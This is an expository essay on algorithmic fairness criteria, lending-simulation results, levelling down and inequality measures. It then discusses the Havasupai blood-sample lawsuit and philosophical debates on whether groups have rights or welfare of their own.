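In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva (2024) connects the two kinds of fairness in another way. He argues that the distance condition is closely related to a group criterion he calls base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the average scores should differ by 12 points. If they differ by 20, the scores exaggerate how different the groups are. To compare the two conditions, we can treat each group as an individual and define the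 distance between two groups as the difference in their base rates. Like Dwork's condition for two people, base rate tracking then forbids the groups' average scores to be further apart than that distance, but it also forbids them to be closer together.

Base rate tracking can detect a bias that weak calibration allows. *Reevaluating COMPAS* notes that COMPAS satisfies weak calibration, which requires a score to correspond to the same risk in both groups but doesn't require the score to equal that risk. Suppose a tool gave a score of 90% to everyone whose true risk was 51% and 10% to everyone whose true risk was 39%. It would be weakly calibrated, but if everyone in one group had the higher risk and everyone in the other had the lower, the tool would turn a 12-point difference between the groups into an 80-point one.

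However, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking, though weaker than full calibration, is still incompatible with equal error rates except in trivial cases. Base rate tracking is weaker because adding 10 points to everyone's score would leave the difference between the averages unchanged, although every score would then be wrong. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, describe another criterion, spanning, which follows from calibration but is compatible with equal error rates in non-trivial cases. The impossibility theorems therefore rule out particular combinations of criteria, and people can still look for weaker criteria that are compatible with each other.

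Group averages can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. If a tool swapped the scores of the safest and most dangerous members within each group, the averages would stay the same and base rate tracking would still hold. Dwork's condition would forbid the swap if many other defendants resembled the members whose scores were swapped and kept their old scores. Inferring from correct averages that individuals were treated fairly would be a mistake much like the ecological fallacy.

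### Hedden: most group criteria are unnecessary

Other philosophers doubt that equal error rates are part of fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, although he accepts that they seem important. One reason for doubt is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. In the earlier example, the court wrongly detained 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend. Suppose police now bring in another 100 people from group A, each with a 20% risk of reoffending, and the court releases them all. Eighty of them would not reoffend, so the false positive rate falls from 20% to about 8% (10 of 130), even though the same 10 people are still in jail and nobody is better off.

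Brian Hedden makes a more general argument with a thought experiment about coins. Each person holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and people enter one of two rooms at random. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled chance is above one half, regardless of the room, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the algorithm's error rates will differ between them. With 80% and 20% coins in the proportions of groups A and B, the false positive rates would be 20% and 6%, the same as in the table. Using other mixtures, Hedden argues that almost all the usual group criteria, with the exception of calibration within groups, can fail even though nobody has been treated unfairly.

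Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions based on facts about one individual from predictions based on data about other people. The label on a coin gives that particular coin's chance of landing heads. COMPAS has no such label for a defendant, so it estimates his risk from what happened to people who gave similar answers. It might be less accurate for members of one group, and a false positive then means that someone suffers for what others like him did. Group criteria may therefore matter for COMPAS even if they do not matter for coins.

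The reply limits what we can conclude from Hedden's example, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates. The example proves that unequal rates can arise without any mistake in the scores, and Chouldechova's identity shows that we should expect this when base rates differ. Unequal rates are a reason to look for bad data, missing information or unjust policing, and ProPublica was right to publish them. An investigator would need other evidence to tell which of these, if any, caused the gap.

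Calibration is not enough for fairness either. *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)* includes an abstract in which Goel, who studies algorithms in criminal justice, warns that calibration gives little assurance that decisions are equitable. Suppose a tool ignored its data on individual members of group A and gave them all a score of 50%. Half of them reoffend, so the score would be perfectly calibrated. But the 50 people with a 20% risk would get the same score as the 50 with an 80% risk, and a court that detained everyone at 50% or above would jail them all.

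Those people would have a complaint even if every other group were treated just as carelessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which concern how others fare, from non-comparative ones. A man who goes to jail because a tool ignored evidence in his favour has a non-comparative complaint, and neither equal error rates nor calibration would resolve it. Research on lending has directly examined the separate question of whether equalising such statistics makes a group's members better off.

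## Lending by credit score: whether equal group statistics benefit members

If a bank approves Black and white applicants at the same rate, Black borrowers may still end up worse off. Several papers on fairness have examined this possibility using the same sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850 and are meant to predict how likely people are to repay their debts. The data also show who defaulted, meaning they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months.

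Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro used these scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay. A bank could change this by setting a separate cutoff for each group, although it might face a legal challenge. Researchers have mainly tested two rules for choosing the cutoffs:

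- Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group.

Many pairs of cutoffs satisfy each rule, so researchers assume that the bank picks the most profitable pair. Hardt and colleagues calculated that equal opportunity would cost the bank less than a quarter as much as demographic parity would.

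### What a loan does to a borrower's score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers after the bank has lent to them. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. If someone's chance of repaying is p, a loan changes her score on average by

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan helps a borrower on average if p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. The bank loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan, and if it loses four times as much, it makes money on average only when p is above four fifths. A bank that cares only about profit therefore approves nobody whom a loan would harm on average, but it also turns down people with p between two thirds and four fifths, whom a loan would help on average.

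A fairness rule can help a group by getting loans to people the bank would have needlessly turned down. But if the bank keeps lowering the group's cutoff, it ends up lending to people who will probably default, and the group's average score starts to fall.

Suppose group A makes up 18% of applicants and group B the other 82%. One unit of profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in score | Bank's average profit | Share of group A | Share of group B |
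|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | 70% |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 | 20% | None |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | 60% | 30% |

The next table shows the most profitable cutoffs under each rule. The changes in score are averages over the whole group, including people who get no loan.

| Rule | A approved | B approved | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
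| Profit alone | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | +36.8 | 100% |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −3.8 | +36.8 | 62% |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 48% | +14.3 | +25.3 | 68% |

Under demographic parity, the bank could approve 40% of both groups, which would be best for A. But for every 100 applicants, the bank gains 0.41 from group B (0.82 × 0.5) and loses 0.36 on group A (0.18 × 2) with each percentage point above 40%. It therefore raises the rate to 70% and lends to half of A's riskiest members. If the groups were the same size, the losses on group A would exceed the gains from group B, and the bank would stop at 40%. Group A would then do better under demographic parity than if the bank sought only profit.

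Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Demographic parity lowers a group's average score if the group is a small enough part of the population and if approving its members at the other group's usual rate would lower that average. For groups of intermediate size, demographic parity can raise the average score more than lending purely for profit does.

In the example, A's average falls although more of its members gain than lose. Out of every 100 members, 45 repay and gain 75 points each, while 25 default and lose 150 each. Judging the rule by the number of members it helps therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from judging it by the average.

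Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too much, and Liu and colleagues found cases in which it harms a group that demographic parity would help. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 40% of group A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while 60% of group B have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance. A bank seeking profit approves only the people with a 90% chance, who make up 40% of A and 60% of B. They include 86% of the people in A who would repay but only 69% of those in B, because many of B's riskier members would also repay. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the two rates is to cut A's approval rate to about 32%, turning down people who would very probably have benefited.

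### Results with the credit scores

Liu and colleagues estimated repayment rates for Black and white people from the 2003 data and assumed that Black people made up 18% of the two groups combined. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and lending for profit alone both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered the group's average score. The bank then needed a 91% chance of repayment to make money, so it was much more cautious about lowering its cutoffs.

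The result may depend on the mix of customers. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021), which uses the same scores, counts 133,165 white people and 18,274 Black people in the data, so Black people make up about 12% of the two groups combined. A bank with those customers would have even more reason to raise the Black approval rate than to lower the white one.

This is evidence that demographic parity can harm the people it is meant to help, but it does not show that real lenders would cause such harm. Liu and colleagues chose the gains and losses in score themselves and assumed that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. A credit score is also a poor measure of welfare. A loan might pay for a car that someone needs for work, and a default might do her much more harm than a 150-point drop in her credit score. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results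 would also hold for other measures of wellbeing, as long as researchers can estimate how a loan changes them.

### Stricter fairness with fewer approvals for everyone

In Liu's model, a loan can harm the borrower. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that a fairness rule can make both groups worse off even if every favourable decision benefits the person who receives it. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who received a favourable decision.

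Hu and Chen studied a common type of classifier that separates people with a straight boundary. They gradually tightened a fairness constraint, which limited how strongly people's distance from the boundary could depend on their group. Each time the constraint changed the boundary, the classifier fitted the data less well, though often nobody's decision changed. When decisions did change, a stricter constraint sometimes left both groups with fewer favourable ones. For example, if approval rates fall from 60% and 40% to 50% and 35%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though a smaller share of each group is approved.

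Hu and Chen showed this with census records of American men and women, using a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint violates the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an outcome that is worse for everyone. They prove that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice. Their proof also concerns whole groups, so a particular woman might be approved under the stricter constraint even though fewer women are.

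### Levelling down

In the lending example, equal opportunity cuts group B's approval rate from 70% to 48% without benefiting group A. The bank could instead approve 40% of A and 70% of B, which would leave A just as well off and let the bank keep 97% of its profit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls such a cut levelling down, and argues that researchers often achieve parity by making the better-treated group worse off.

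Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can catch more cases among Black patients by classifying those whose risk is uncertain as high risk, although this leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, catching more cases this way produces too many false alarms. The developers can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but that leaves more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patients.

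Levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate program that satisfies a parity rule. Changing a program's least certain decisions reduces its accuracy the least, so changing a few of these in each group reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-treated group all the way to the other's level.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used fairness toolkits on standard examples. Fairlearn, run on census income data, improved results for the worse-treated group and reduced them for the better-treated group under all three parity rules they tried. One of the methods in IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on women and men in a set of German credit records. Developers can easily overlook this loss because they usually report only the gap between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite image-recognition research in which most fairness methods narrowed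 the gap by detecting fewer true cases in every group.

They propose instead to set a minimum acceptable rate for each group, which they call levelling up. In the lending example, a minimum approval rate of 40% would give group A the best available result and leave group B's result unchanged.

The objection does not apply when one group must lose for another to gain. If a bank has money for only 100 loans, it can approve more people from group A only by approving fewer from group B. But a lower approval rate does not always harm a group's members. If the bank had been lending to people in B who were likely to default, they might be better off being refused.

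### Reasons to require parity anyway

*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) proves that for any designer who maximises social welfare and any designer who imposes one of the usual parity rules, there is some population for which the two would choose different algorithms. The paper concludes that defenders of parity need a justification other than social welfare, not that parity is a mistake.

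One such justification is equal standing. If a bank approves 70% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, Black people, including those who never apply, may reasonably feel that the bank treats them as second-class customers. They may want the same chance of approval even if some would be better off without a loan, just as people want the vote whether or not it makes them happier.

This argument has two readings. If being treated as an inferior makes people's lives worse, then parity benefits members of the group in a way credit scores do not capture. Liu's calculation would be incomplete, but the disagreement would still be about welfare. If equal standing matters even when it makes nobody's life better, the argument's defenders have to reject Goodin's test, under which a change can be better for a society only if it is better for some member. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that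 levelling down is a poor way to express equal respect. A hospital that let more white patients' cancers go undetected to improve a statistic would not be showing concern for anyone, and white patients might come to resent Black patients for it.

The other justification is biased data. Suppose the bank's records leave out rent payments, and the people in group A whom it rates as 40% likely to repay are really 70% likely to. A loan then raises their scores by 7.5 points on average instead of lowering them by 60. Demographic parity, which lowered A's average by 3.8 points in the table, now raises it by 16.5, more than either of the other rules does. Liu and colleagues proved that a bank that systematically underestimates a group lends it too little, and that such errors make fairness rules more likely to help.

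This is a stronger argument for demographic parity in lending, because researchers can test it. If people just below the cutoff repay more often than predicted, the bank should lend to more of them. But if the predictions are accurate, equal approval rates will not correct any error, and the people who default will bear much of the harm.

### Inequality inside groups

A rule that equalises group averages can also make members of the same group more unequal. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure this with an index that economists use for incomes. If an algorithm gives n people benefits b₁ to bₙ, with an average of μ, the version they used in their experiments is

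unfairness = (1/2n) × the sum of [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

This equals half the variance divided by the square of the average, or half the squared coefficient of variation. It is 0 if everyone benefits equally. Like the variance, it splits exactly into a between-group part, calculated as if everyone received their group's average, and a within-group part.

Suppose that a developer replaces one algorithm with another, and four people's benefits change as follows:

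| | Group A | Group B | Group averages | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| After | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The gap between the groups is gone, but overall inequality is five times as large as before. An auditor who compared only the group averages would approve of the change, even though the member of A who went from 2 to 0 would have good reason to object.

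Speicher and colleagues proved that any attempt to minimise the between-group part alone carries this risk. Suppose one algorithm has the lowest possible total. If a second algorithm has a smaller between-group part and a different total, its total must be higher. Switching from the first to the second therefore increases the within-group part by more than it reduces the between-group part.

They also tested the index on the COMPAS data, dividing defendants by race and sex. For one standard model, total unfairness reached nearly 0.6 at some cutoffs, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. They then constrained a model to make its false predictions of reoffending more equal between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened this constraint, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total unfairness rose over part of the range.

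Discrimination can be important even when the between-group part is small. The index does not depend on who receives each benefit, so, like WHO's measure of health inequality, it cannot show whether inequality comes from discrimination. The between-group part also grows as researchers divide people into more groups, and it accounts for all the unfairness when each person is a separate group.

The results also depend on what counts as a benefit. To measure individual fairness, Speicher and colleagues assign 1 to anyone who gets the decision they deserve, 0 to someone wrongly refused and 2 to someone wrongly approved. In lending, the highest benefit would go to people who receive a loan and default, whom Liu and colleagues count as harmed. Speicher and colleagues allow other values, but whoever uses the measure has to choose them.

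The index also requires more than cardinal information, because it makes sense only if zero benefit has a definite meaning. Adding 1 to every benefit leaves the gaps between people unchanged, but it lowers the totals in the example from 0.06 and 0.28 to 0.02 and 0.10. When two algorithms have different average benefits, adding the same amount to every benefit can reverse which one appears more unequal.

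### Judging decisions by welfare

Levelling down can also improve an inequality index. If all four people in the example received 1, the index would be 0, although nobody would be better off and two would be worse off. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure that avoids this. The paper borrows Rawls's idea of a person who chooses between policies without knowing whose life she will lead. She would want benefits to be large on average, but would also worry about ending up with very little.

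We can represent her caution by taking the square root of each benefit before averaging, so that a gain matters more to someone who has less. The original benefits of 2, 2, 1 and 1 then score 1.21. Benefits of 3, 0, 2 and 1 score 1.04, and giving everyone 1 scores 1.00. She would choose the original algorithm, although it is the only one of the three with a gap between the group averages. If she did not mind risk, she would be indifferent between the first two, since both average 1.5.

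According to Hu and Chen, Heidari and colleagues would make such a measure a constraint in training, so that a developer seeks accuracy without letting welfare fall too low. The method does not compare groups, because the person behind the veil could turn out to be anyone. It therefore cannot detect discrimination that leaves the overall distribution of benefits unchanged. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) does compare groups, but proposes equalising their welfare instead of their approval rates. This would prevent a bank from counting harmful loans as an advantage, but the bank could still satisfy the rule by making the better-off group worse off.

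Hu and Chen suggest using welfare to examine decisions already made. Any allocation can be treated as the best one for a planner who gives some people's welfare more weight than others'. If a little more credit would help Ann twice as much as Bob, and the planner still thinks the present allocation is best, she must be giving Bob's welfare twice the weight of Ann's. Adding up these weights by race or sex would show whose interests a lender was in effect favouring. But calculating the weights requires comparing how much different people gain from credit, which approval rates don't measure.

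Liu and colleagues offer a more practical alternative, maximising the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the lending example, the bank would approve 40% of A and 70% of B and lose 3% of its profit. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training method for pursuing such long-term goals in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. The user defines an unfair long-term effect and chooses an acceptable chance of error, and the method keeps the probability of returning an unfair classifier below that level. Under mild assumptions and with enough data, it will find a fair classifier if one exists.

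These methods need good evidence about how decisions affect people, which is harder to obtain than approval rates. A bank can observe whether its borrowers repay, but not what would have happened to them without a loan, or whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that the population of loan applicants changes with the economy. A cutoff that helped a group's members when jobs were plentiful could harm them in a recession.

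## The Havasupai blood samples and the question of harm to a group

A bank that treats a group badly in its lending harms the group by harming its members. A tribe also has a government, a territory and an account of its origins, so it might suffer a loss beyond those of its individual members. The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, claimed both kinds of harm after university researchers used members' blood for studies that the members said they had never agreed to.

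### From diabetes to schizophrenia and migration

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but she soon applied for a grant to study it and won. The judges took most of these facts from an investigation commissioned by the university's governing board. They read them in the light most favourable to the Havasupai because they were deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

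The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. By 1992 the researchers had taken blood from more than 200 people. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the number at about 400 by 1994, and reports that all of them signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The donors believed this meant diabetes. Markow has said she had permission for wider studies, according to History News Network's *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics committee had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia.

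The diabetes research soon ended. Markow reported in 1991 that members of the tribe differed too little genetically for her to conclude that genes explained the disease. But researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations, and papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration papers conflicted with the Havasupai belief that the tribe originated in the Grand Canyon.

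In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission and got no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

Two lawsuits followed in 2004. The Tribe demanded $50 million for itself and for the members it represented. Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately and offered to settle for $10 million. A federal court dismissed several claims, including those the Tribe had brought on its members' behalf, but allowed the Tribe to pursue others, such as fraud and trespass. A state court then ruled against both sets of plaintiffs because their notices had not given facts to support the sums they wanted. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in 2008.

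In April 2010 the two sides settled. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced an apology, the return of the blood to the Tribe, money for 41 individual plaintiffs, and cooperation on health, education and economic development, including a search for funds to build a clinic and a high school. The plaintiffs received $700,000, or about $17,000 each if shared equally. Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what consent researchers need for stored samples. It also left open whether a tribe can suffer harm apart from its members.

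### Three sets of harms

The claims and the later commentary describe harms to different parties:

| Who was harmed | Harms |
|---|---|
| People who gave blood | Loss of control over their blood and genetic information, distress, violation of religious beliefs, fear of clinics |
| Members who gave none | Stigma from research on schizophrenia and inbreeding, a public challenge to their beliefs about their origins |
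| The Tribe | Breach of its agreement with the university, invasion of its "cultural and religious privacy", doubt cast on the story behind its claim to the canyon |

The evidence of harm is strongest for the donors. The *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Reply Brief* (2008) lists worry about where the samples were, fear of seeking medical attention, and fear of giving blood even for a diagnosis. These are lawyers' summaries, and the trial judge complained that they did not say which plaintiff had which fear. But the journalist Bommersbach interviewed a donor who no longer goes to the village clinic because the researchers had drawn her blood there.

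Some donors may have been worse off before they knew about the later studies. If welfare consists of pleasant experience, the studies did not make donors worse off until they learned of them in 2003. But if it consists of getting what one wants, a donor who wanted her blood used only for diabetes research was worse off from the day someone used it for something else. Someone who counts only losses to individuals can therefore count more than the donors' distress.

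A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai describes the whole tribe, including members who gave no blood. In a tribe of 650, it may even affect how outsiders see children born after the blood was taken. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding are highly taboo subjects in Havasupai culture. The Tribe's first notice of claim covered the Tribe itself and the members who had taken part in the project, but it did not mention the other members separately.

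The Tribe's own losses are harder to identify. The university dealt with the tribal council, so the Tribe was itself a party to the agreement. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes the origin story as the basis of the Tribe's sovereignty and of its claim to be guardian of the canyon. A dissertation could make such a claim less persuasive to outsiders, though it would not take away anyone's land.

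The appeal judges did not need to decide whether losses like these were distinct from the members' own losses. They accepted the Tribe's notice partly because unauthorised tests on blood "naturally give rise to subjective personal injury". The precedents they cited concerned injuries to individuals, namely government workers whose employer had secretly tested them for syphilis and a student whose school had tested him for HIV. The ruling let the Tribe continue its case, but it is not evidence that the Tribe had a welfare of its own.

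### Counting only the members' losses

In *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), Michael Hartney defends a strict form of value individualism in which only human lives have ultimate value. He concludes that groups have no moral rights.

This view can still account for what happened to the Tribe. If researchers can disregard an agreement with the council, members lose a body that could have protected them. If the origin story loses its authority, people who live by it may lose something important. An individualist can also support a legal right for the Tribe to sue, since a council can investigate a university more easily than 650 people can separately. But she thinks that once we have counted every effect on every person, including people not yet born, there is nothing left to count.

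Daniel Hausman, who defended comparing health between social classes as evidence about individuals, distinguishes harm to individuals because they belong to a group from harm to the group itself in *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007). The second kind applies to what he calls structured groups, which last over time and have an organisation and interests of their own. A Havasupai woman who meets prejudice because of a paper on schizophrenia is harmed as a member of a group, while the breach of the council's agreement harms a structured group.

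Hausman's distinction allows groups to have interests, but it is compatible with value individualism. A company has an interest in avoiding bankruptcy, and we can say that a fire harmed it without supposing that the company's survival matters apart from its workers, owners and customers. The Tribe could likewise have real interests that matter only because of people.

### Interests that many people share

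The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts that only human interests justify rights, but thinks that some rights belong to people jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his three conditions for a collective right:

1. Some human interest justifies placing a duty on somebody.
2. It is the interest that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, meaning a good that is available to all of them.
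3. No single member's interest in that good is enough to justify the duty.

If interests can be added up, we can express the idea in symbols. Let n be the number of members, v the importance of the good to each of them, and c the importance that an interest must have to justify the duty. The members have a collective right when

v < c < nv

Suppose that only an interest of at least 100 would justify making a university consult the tribal council before every new study. If consultation is worth 1 to each of 650 members, no member could demand it alone, but their combined interest of 650 would justify it.

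This helps most with the members who gave no blood. A donor's interest in deciding what happens to her blood is enough by itself to require researchers to ask her, so she has an ordinary individual right. Her neighbour's interest in avoiding stigma may be too weak to stop a study of someone else's blood, but the same interest, shared by hundreds of neighbours, may be strong enough.

On Raz's account, whether a group has a right depends partly on its size. If the threshold were 1,000 people, the Havasupai would have no right to consultation, while a tribe of 2,000 with the same beliefs would. Denise Réaume and Yael Tamir object to deriving rights from the sum of members' interests, partly because rights are supposed to protect people from being outnumbered. Peter Jones, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that numbers are hard to ignore when, for example, a government decides whether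 to provide services in a minority language. Raz can also say that outsiders' interests count, since people elsewhere may value the survival of a small culture. Even so, a small and unpopular tribe would have a weaker claim than a large or admired one, a serious drawback in a theory meant to protect minorities.

Jones calls rights like these collective, meaning that the members hold them together as "their" right. He contrasts them with corporate rights, which the group holds as a single entity, as "its" right. Adina Preda, in *Group rights and shared interests*, notes that Raz's approach can treat groups ranging from stamp collectors to nations as individuals with a shared interest. Jones goes further than Raz, arguing that the members need nothing in common beyond a shared interest. His example is the pedestrians of a busy city, who may together have a right to safe walkways although none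 of them has one alone.

### Groups with interests of their own

The political scientist Vernon Van Dyke took the corporate view of ethnic communities. He argued in the 1970s that some of them have moral rights as units, and that liberal theory had overlooked these communities by focusing on the individual and the state. Defenders of this view often argue from a group's continuity over time. Some of the Havasupai who dealt with the university in 1990 will have died before the settlement, and others were born in between, but the same tribe made the agreement and received the apology. If the right to that apology had belonged to the members jointly, its holder would have changed with every birth and death.

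Jones also gives the example of a football club that wants to drop a player in poor form. The player has an interest in staying in the team, but as a member of the club he also shares its interest in winning. His interest as a member depends on the club's, so we cannot find the club's interest by adding up what each player wants for himself.

These examples show that we often have to mention a group to explain what its members want, but not that the group's interest matters in itself. The club's success may matter only because players and supporters care about it, and the university's old promise may matter because it still affects living Havasupai.

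Miodrag Jovanović makes the stronger claim that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups can have value apart from their members' wellbeing. He does not extend this to companies or trade unions, because law creates them. Dwight Newman agrees that groups can have interests that are not just the sum of individual interests, but holds that individual wellbeing is what ultimately matters. In his review of Jovanović's book, Newman (2020) argues that irreducibly collective rights do not depend on the stronger claim, and that insisting on it may make such rights harder to establish in practice.

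Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, objects that Raz and Jones treat individualism like a religious principle that nobody may question. He prefers the corporate view of peoples he finds in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*. Seymour can fairly ask individualists for an argument, and they have at least two. One is Robert Goodin's test, on which a change can be better for a society only if it is better for some member. The other is that groups have no feelings of their own, so a tribe does not suffer in addition to the people in it.

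### Agents whose good does not count separately

The argument from feeling is decisive only if welfare consists of experience. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a group might have welfare too, provided it can want things. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups can. In their account, a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent.

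A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. In an invented example, a council of three will approve a study only if it would help patients and respect the tribe's beliefs.

| | Helps patients? | Respects beliefs? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The councillors reject the study by two to one if they vote on it directly, but approve it if they vote on each question and follow the results. The council's decision therefore depends on its voting procedure as well as its members' opinions. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but do not reduce to them in any simple way.

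They also regard such groups as persons of a kind, because they can make agreements, take on obligations and answer for breaking them. Yet they too are value individualists, though they count other sentient beings as well as humans. They think groups should have only the rights that benefit individuals, and fewer rights than people have, because powerful organisations can easily threaten a single person. On this view, the Havasupai Tribe could hold the university to its agreement, and it would have that power because the power benefits people.

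This combination seems consistent, because being able to act is different from being able to fare well or badly. List and Pettit do not think that a robot would have rights merely because it was an agent. The combination is harder to defend for someone who identifies welfare with satisfied desires. If the council wants the samples back, and wanting is enough for welfare, she has to explain why the council's desire counts for less than Tilousi's. She might answer that only the desires of conscious beings contribute to welfare, but then her theory has to include experience.

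### A language that nobody misses

The rival views are easiest to compare in a case where a group ends and no individual loses. Hartney discusses Michael McDonald's example of a linguistic minority whose children would do better by adopting the majority's language, although their own might then disappear. McDonald suggests that teaching them the minority language might benefit the linguistic group rather than the children. Hartney asks whether this means that the group has an interest beyond its members' interests, or only that some members' interests conflict with the members' total interest. If 10 children each gained 2 units of welfare by switching and 50 older speakers each lost 1, the members would lose 30 units overall, so we could regret the switch without supposing that the group had any interest of its own.

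To test the views, we have to imagine a case without those losses. Suppose that the last forty speakers of a language are old and also speak English. Their grandchildren speak only English and live exactly as well as they would have with both. The old people do not mind that the language will end with them, and nobody elsewhere, now or in the future, would have gained from its survival. When the last speaker dies, has anything bad happened apart from her death?

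Hartney's view implies that nothing bad has happened. He also warns against comparing the end of a group to the death of a person, because a group can end when its members leave as well as when they die. Raz's conditions imply the same, since no human interest is at stake. So does List and Pettit's view, even if a tribal council had formally resolved to keep the language alive. Newman could say that the community's interests had suffered, but he would deny that this matters ultimately. Only a view like Jovanović's implies a loss.

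The views also apply to different groups:

| View | A category, such as women | A community, such as speakers of a language | An organised body, such as a tribe with a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartney | Only members' interests count | Only members' interests count | Only members' interests count |
| Raz, as Jones extends him | Members can share a right | Members can share a right | Members can share a right |
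| Van Dyke | Not covered | Some ethnic communities have rights | Covered if it is also such a community |
| Jovanović | Not covered | Can have value of its own | Covered if it is also a people |
| Newman | Not covered | Has interests if it has shared values and a structure | Has interests |
| List and Pettit | Not an agent | Not an agent | An agent with limited rights |

Many people will still feel that the end of the language is a loss. One explanation is that the story is hard to believe. Real languages hardly ever die without harming anyone, and we may be reacting to the grief and isolation that usually accompany their deaths.

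Another explanation is that the language itself was valuable. People mourn a cathedral that burns down without thinking the fire was bad for the cathedral in the way it would be bad for a person. If a language is valuable like that, its loss makes the world worse, but it does not follow that its community is worse off. The remainder thesis also requires that the community had a welfare and lost some of it. The sense of loss gives little support to this claim, though the example does not refute it.

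### Counting some people more than once

Suppose we nevertheless decide that groups have a good of their own, and add it to the good of individuals:

total = members' welfare + groups' good

If a group does better when its members do, this sum counts some people more heavily than others. Suppose that each group's good rises by a fraction a of whatever a member gains. When someone who belongs to k groups gains u, the total rises by

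(1 + ak)u

If *a* is 0.2, a gain of 10 to someone in three groups adds 16 to the total, while the same gain to someone in none adds 10. A doctor with one dose of a medicine would have to give it to the person in three groups, even if the other patient would gain 15 from it. This is hard to accept, since nobody should get less medicine because they belong to fewer groups.

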